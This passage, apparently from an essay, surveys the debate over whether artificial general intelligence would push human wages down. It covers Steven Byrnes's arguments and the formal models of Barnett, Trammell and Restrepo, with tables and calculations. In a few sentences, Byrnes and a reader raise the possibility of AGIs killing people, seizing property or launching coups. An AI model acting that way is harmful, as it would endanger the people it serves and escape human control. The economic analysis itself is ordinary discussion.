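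Cheap AGI leads to starvation wages only if its rental price also falls. In the earlier example of a $25,000 unit that does $50,000 of work a year, a person able to do the same work could also charge nearly $50,000, and the economy would be growing by 195% a year. If Principles A and B both hold, as they do there, the explosion that Byrnes predicts comes with good human wages. Wages collapse if the value of a unit's work falls along with its cost, as in the last row of the earlier table. Byrnes would then get both the explosion and the starvation wages he expects, but he would have to give up Principle A as well as Principle C.

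Byrnes also reaches this conclusion by arguing that human work would be worth less than nothing. In a footnote to another essay, he compares people in an AGI economy to a moody seven-year-old today. An office or high-tech factory would pay to keep the child out, and if the child could legally start a company, it would never get beyond a lemonade stand. He originally wrote about a "not-particularly-bright" child and an ordinary factory, but changed this after a reader objected that seven-year-olds did useful farm work in the 18th century and could stock shelves now if the law allowed it. Byrnes replied that a child might be useful in a small candy shop but hardly in a modern jelly bean factory, where mistakes and supervision would cost more than the child's work is worth. He said builders wouldn't use even free horses for the same reason.

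This is plausible for workplaces that AGI has designed for itself. The middle column of the doctor table is a milder case, because the human does the patient some good but takes up an appointment that the AI would have used better. The claim is less convincing for work people can do alone. Someone picking strawberries in a separate field gets in nobody's way, although there may be a better use for the field.

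One reader thought people might find a niche preparing new places for robots to work in. Byrnes answered that robots can string their own cables, just as humans never needed extraterrestrials to prepare new places for them. He found that mules still have a tiny niche in rich countries, but he attributes this to immature technology. Nobody can yet build a machine that turns grass into copies of itself, but he expects that AGI will.

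### What it costs to keep a person alive

A human body runs on about 100 watts. One of Tabarrok's critics called this a biologically imposed minimum wage and asked what would happen once a better worker ran on ten watts. An economist objected on X that this is a cost, not a minimum wage. Byrnes replied that it has the same effect, since people with no other wealth cannot accept pay too low to keep them alive. The argument depends on AGI renting for little more than the cost of its energy. While chips are scarce, AGI will rent for more, and people can earn more too.

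Ten watts is an ambitious target, as an H100 draws up to 700. But growing food uses land inefficiently. Crops turn less than 1% of the sunlight on a field into edible energy, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. The land that supplies one person's 100 watts of food energy could supply at least 2,000 watts of electricity, enough for nearly three H100s. By Shulman's estimate, each H100 does about as much calculation as a brain. With good enough software, machines might already make better use of farmland than people do, though they don't need it yet because there is plenty of desert.

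Smith gives a similar account of the horses. Their feed became cheaper, but cars and trucks made better use of city land and of the human effort that went into stables. He worries that AI's owners could likewise bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel or food. He cites the precedent of the Colorado River, where farm businesses take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

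People who own enough land and tools could ignore AGI and go on farming, building and cutting each other's hair. AGI adds opportunities for them to trade without removing the old ones. Starvation is a danger mainly for people who have to rent land or buy food in competition with AGI's owners, including nearly everyone in cities.

### Income without wages

Tabarrok's last reason for optimism is that humans will own the AIs and spend the proceeds partly on each other. He notes that Google's search engine is free and that the money it saves people goes to things like restaurant tips and healthcare. Professional chess survives even though computers play far better, and some customers will always want handmade goods.

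Byrnes accepts that people may keep jobs that depend on their appeal to human customers. But he argues that if those are the only jobs, and everyone also buys goods made by AGI, human wealth will drain to whoever owns the AGI. The customers need another source of income, such as capital, welfare or charity. He then asks why it matters whether people with such an income are employable.

It matters to anyone who owns no capital, but even a small transfer would soon be worth a lot. In the example with 195% growth, diverting 1% of income from new machines would reduce growth to 193%. After five years the economy would be more than 200 times its original size, and 1% of it would be more than twice its original output. Owners could spend that on haircuts and human doctors, or governments could tax it and distribute it. Smith suggested to Newman that governments could nationalize natural resources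 and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. He thought this would be easier than taking over the AI itself.

An essay from EIG, an American think tank, makes the same point about affordability and calls redistribution a political challenge, not an economic one. One reader found this "utterly ridiculous", given how fiercely Americans oppose the modest redistribution they already have.

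Byrnes's deeper worry is that ownership might not last. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he complains that economics courses prove trade is better than isolation but neglect a third option, killing people and taking their property. He told a reader that people without capital have a great chance of doing well if some humans still own capital, nobody fears violence or expropriation, and people can still enforce laws against harms such as new kinds of pollution, but he expects something far worse.

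## What economists' models and economists themselves say

Byrnes and most of the people who disagree with him argue in words. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett and the economists Philip Trammell and Pascual Restrepo have instead used equations to work out what full automation would do to wages, and they reach different answers. None of them was replying to Byrnes, but each keeps some of his principles and drops or ignores others.

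### Scarce land

Barnett starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula that raises each of an economy's inputs to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With made-up powers, it might be

output = *T* × *L*⁰·⁶ × *K*⁰·³ × *W*⁰·¹

where *T* is the level of technology, *L* the number of workers, *K* the quantity of buildings and equipment, and *W* the amount of land. The powers add up to 1, so doubling workers, equipment and land doubles output. AGIs count as workers, because by Barnett's definition they can replace people in every task. The wage is the marginal product of labor, which here is 0.6 times output per worker.

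Suppose AGI multiplies the number of workers by 100. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 16% of its old level. Barnett thinks something like this could happen for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge project. If equipment also grows 100-fold, the wage falls only to 63% of its old level. The remaining loss occurs because investors cannot add land, and a 58% improvement in technology would offset it.

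He thinks AGI's inventions could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AGIs mean lower wages, just as more people meant lower wages before the Industrial Revolution. Wages couldn't stay below subsistence then because hungry populations shrank. AGIs need only energy, so their wages could settle below what humans need to live. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

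These odds don't come from the formula. The 30,000-year calculation shows that progress must end someday, not that it will end this century. Limited land alone also lowers wages slowly in the example, where multiplying workers and equipment by a million still leaves the wage at a quarter of its old level. But people need food, and growing food takes land. With 100 times as many workers, the wage buys 63% as many goods in general but only 1% as much land. General improvements in technology don't help workers afford more land, because they raise rents as much as wages. People would need technology that grows more food per acre.

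Barnett accepts Principle B, since he expects AGIs to multiply at least as fast as factories can make hardware. He accepts Principle A only as long as inventions more than offset the shortage of land. He doesn't forecast how fast the economy would grow, so he takes no position on Principle C.

### Whether machines help people or crowd them out

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell asks what one has to assume for wages to fall. Almost every economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the labor share, so total wages could rise or fall. Which happens depends on how easily machines substitute for people and on whether doubling both machines and people doubles output (returns to scale).

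The table uses simple versions of his formulas, with labor fixed at one unit (*L* = 1) and the number of machines (*K*) rising from 1 to 100.

| Output | Wage with 1 machine | Wage with 100 machines | Labor share with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√*K* + √*L*)² | 2 | 11 | 9% |
| *K* + *L* | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| √(*K* + *L*) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

In the first row, machines can produce everything alone but work somewhat better alongside people, and the wage is 1 + √*K*. In the second, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and an extra person adds one unit of output however many machines there are. In the third, they are also perfect substitutes, but returns to scale are decreasing, perhaps because both need the same land and minerals. As a result, each extra machine makes every person less productive.

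Trammell says people without training in economics often assume decreasing returns without noticing. They ask why anyone would pay them a decent wage when a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, much as one of Tabarrok's readers asked about the $0.25 machine. If returns are constant, a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work is worth a day's pay, and the owner of the power plant will charge that much for it. The worry is sound for a single industry, where more output lowers the price, but it doesn't automatically apply to a whole economy. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation near today's conditions, because only a small share of output pays for natural resources, but an economy that doubled every few months would soon leave those conditions.

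Economists also tend to forget that capital has different uses and that its owners can move it between them. They therefore reason that more machines can't lower wages if machines help people even a little. In a simple version of Trammell's example, some machines are robots that work alone, others are tools that people use, and the robots become ten times as productive. The owners then move capital into robots until people have a hundredth of the tools they had, and the wage falls by 90%. If the tools improve as fast as the robots, wages rise instead.

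Even when robots are perfect substitutes and returns are constant, the formulas don't determine the level of wages. In another of his examples, investors choose between building robots and building equipment that both robots and people use. If equipment contributes a third of output, making robots a thousand times cheaper relative to equipment cuts the wage to a tenth. If robots and equipment get cheaper together, the wage doesn't fall. Principle B applies to both robots and equipment, so it isn't enough by itself to predict what people will earn.

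In *AGI Scenarios*, Korinek and Suh (2024) calculated that wages would stagnate at a low level, and they warned that scarce inputs nobody can reproduce might push them lower still. Trammell rejects the calculation. Korinek and Suh had to choose which features of today's economy to hold fixed while machines became perfect substitutes, and he argues that a different choice could have produced any wage.

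A commenter who was evidently Barnett replied that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. This puzzled another reader, because one writer had made starvation wages sound fairly likely, while the other had made any fall in wages sound like a strange coincidence. The first commenter answered that he found the conditions plausible. Trammell then said he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because he also worried about owners moving capital away from human workers.

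His models assume the plentiful machines that Principle B predicts. Principle A also holds in the second row of the table, where the hundredth machine adds as much as the first, but not in the third row. He doesn't say how quickly the number of machines would grow, so his models don't settle whether Principle C holds.

### Paying people for the computing they save

Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises the AI company Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods or doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth. His examples include literature, hospitality and, he suspects, academic economics. He assumes that AGI can do any task with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

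He proves that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may go on doing some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

output = *m* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the world's computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace every human worker, and *m* is the output that one more unit of computing adds. (Restrepo calls this constant *A*, but it has nothing to do with Principle A.) A person whose work would take five units of computing to replace earns 5*m*, however large the economy becomes. Output eventually grows as fast as computing does, wages stop rising, and the labor share, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), falls towards zero. Supplementary work offers no escape, because someone would automate it if the pay rose above the cost of the computing.

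The labor share could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers in 2023. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing all eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the computing available in 2023. Computing would have to double more than sixteen times from its 2023 level before the labor share fell to half.

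Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If a few workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much outside it. Individuals can still lose, especially if a new program suddenly automates the last task that only they could do. He admits that the argument fails if production needs something else in fixed supply, because the zone would have to compete with AGI for it. Barnett's land is an example. The workers in the zone would also need tools, which Restrepo's model leaves out and which Trammell's capital owners might prefer to give to robots.

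The owners of computing would do better to use it for all the bottleneck tasks than to leave half of them to people. If AGI did only half, the human half would not expand, and growth would stall. People and AGI would therefore not specialize completely according to comparative advantage. Restrepo notes that even in David Ricardo's original theory of trade, a large country may produce both goods and set their relative price. To adapt the earlier example, suppose Ben shares a house with a thousand Anas. He still only cooks, but some of the Anas cook too. An Ana can make a dinner in half an hour, so nobody will pay Ben more for one than an Ana earns in that time. He takes an hour to make it, so he earns half as much per hour as an Ana.

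Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. If AGI also does scientific research, output grows faster than computing. Depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, computing growth of 20% a year might bring output growth of 30%. He says this needn't lead to an explosion, because that would require an exploding amount of computing. But Byrnes argues that owners will use AGI's output to build more computing, which would make computing's growth depend on *m* and on the cost of building a unit, as in the earlier formula for growth. Restrepo's model keeps Principle A, since computing never loses its value *m* however much of it there is. The model assumes the abundance that Principle B predicts, and whether it agrees with Principle C depends on the growth rate one assumes for computing.

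### The complaint about economics courses

In an August post first titled *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) argued that the words "labor" and "capital" mislead economists. The words separate humans from everything else, a difference he considers superficial, and carry the assumptions that workers learn new jobs and start companies while equipment needs someone to use it. Because AGI isn't human, he argued, economists call it capital and expect it to behave like an injection-molding machine.

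His other main complaint was that the habit of thinking in trades leaves out killing and robbery. People who have watched films about robots or studied colonialism will ask what AGIs would want, who would have the weapons, and whether AGIs that were friendly at first would stay friendly, but Byrnes thinks economics students learn to stop asking these questions.

The three models don't support the complaint about words. Barnett counts AGI as labor, Trammell counts robots as capital, and Restrepo puts computing in its own category. When Trammell writes output as *K* + *L*, he calls the machines capital but treats them exactly like workers. Byrnes told one reader that he objected more to the snap judgments economists acquire over years of studying ordinary economies than to their formal models.

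The complaint about trade is stronger, because the three models assume competitive markets in which nobody steals. Economists have studied violence, though, and Jack Hirshleifer spent much of his career on the choice between producing things and fighting over them. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating computing as a public resource. Trammell expects most people to live on investments or redistribution, and he thinks full automation could make redistribution more popular because taxing robots doesn't make them work less. Both ideas require governments that can still tax whoever controls the AGIs.

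Byrnes named two prominent economists and accused one of them, Tyler Cowen, of not understanding what people who fear powerful AI are talking about. One reader pointed out that Cowen had described AI as partly an increase in labor, partly an increase in capital and partly an increase in productivity, not just as capital. Cowen remains an optimist, and the Hoover Institution (2026) introduced a February interview by saying that he wasn't worried about AI's effects on the workplace.

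The other was Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Byrnes objected that Acemoglu had assumed, without saying so, that no new technique would go far beyond today's language models in that time. He allowed that the assumption might be right, but he wanted it stated in the first sentence of Acemoglu's paper. That request is fair, but the assumption is a forecast about technology, and a computer scientist with no training in economics could make it too.

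### Replies from economists and others

Most direct responses to Byrnes were comments on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, often posted under pseudonyms. No economist seems to have answered him in a journal. Jakub Growiec, a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, agreed with him under his own name. Growiec called himself a "doomer" and said that his colleagues assume AI will always be a tool in people's hands.

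Five months earlier, Growiec (2025) had proposed a different division in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, based on a paper with Julia Jabłońska and Aleksandra Parteka. Hardware performs physical actions and includes machines and human muscle. Software provides the instructions and includes human thought and computer programs. Production needs both, but machines can replace people within each category, as when a tractor replaces muscle or AGI replaces thought. Growiec expects this to make growth roughly ten times faster, limited eventually by the growth of computing, and to push the labor share towards zero. The division suits AGI better than the old one because AGI's algorithms are easy to copy, while its chips and robots must be manufactured. He has also complained that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, which would give economists a professional reason to keep the old categories even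 if they understand AGI.

Byrnes's post prompted an economics teacher to write *How Econ 101 makes us blinder on trade, morals, jobs with AI*. The teacher thinks Byrnes missed the main cause of economists' blindness, which is that they spent two centuries correctly telling people that machines would not destroy jobs. Earlier machines extended what a brain could do, but AGI replaces the brain. The teacher also doubts that earlier machines were bound to spare jobs. If people had wanted only more wheat and bigger cars, instead of an endless variety of new things, machines might have impoverished most workers long ago. On this view, Principle A has held partly because people happen to want variety.

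One reader found the post needlessly uncharitable, since most academics doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so and a growing number of economists do study what would happen if it did. Trammell and Korinek's work on self-reproducing machines and Restrepo's model are examples. Responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praised him for defining AGI in economic terms. Byrnes apologized for his tone ("I might have overdone it on the sass, sorry") and said that next time he would write "worse" instead of "dumber". But he denied that the dispute was about the next decade. People plan for the climate of 2100, he said, and anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would think about it constantly.

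Another reader argued that economists and LessWrong's members disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and that economists ignore the possibility of AGIs founding companies or launching coups because they don't expect AGIs to be capable of it. Byrnes said he was criticizing economists who find the idea of AGI incoherent because it implies growth that has never happened, not those who simply don't forecast AGI. The reader replied that many people outside economics have the same blind spot. Byrnes agreed, and conceded that he might be wrong about why some economists think as they do. His evidence was his own conversations and reading, which can't show whether economics training causes the problem.

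The criticism has continued outside the forums, where Ferguson (2026) accused mainstream economists of tunnel vision in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*. But economists don't share a single view. A new study of their labor-market forecasts, cited in a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, found that they disagree widely. In the interview, transcribed as *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Imas says nobody has the data to know how people would spend the money automation saves them. He suggests assuming the labor share has fallen to zero and working out what could have caused it. Ricardo at first expected machines to benefit everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* arguing that they could seriously harm workers.
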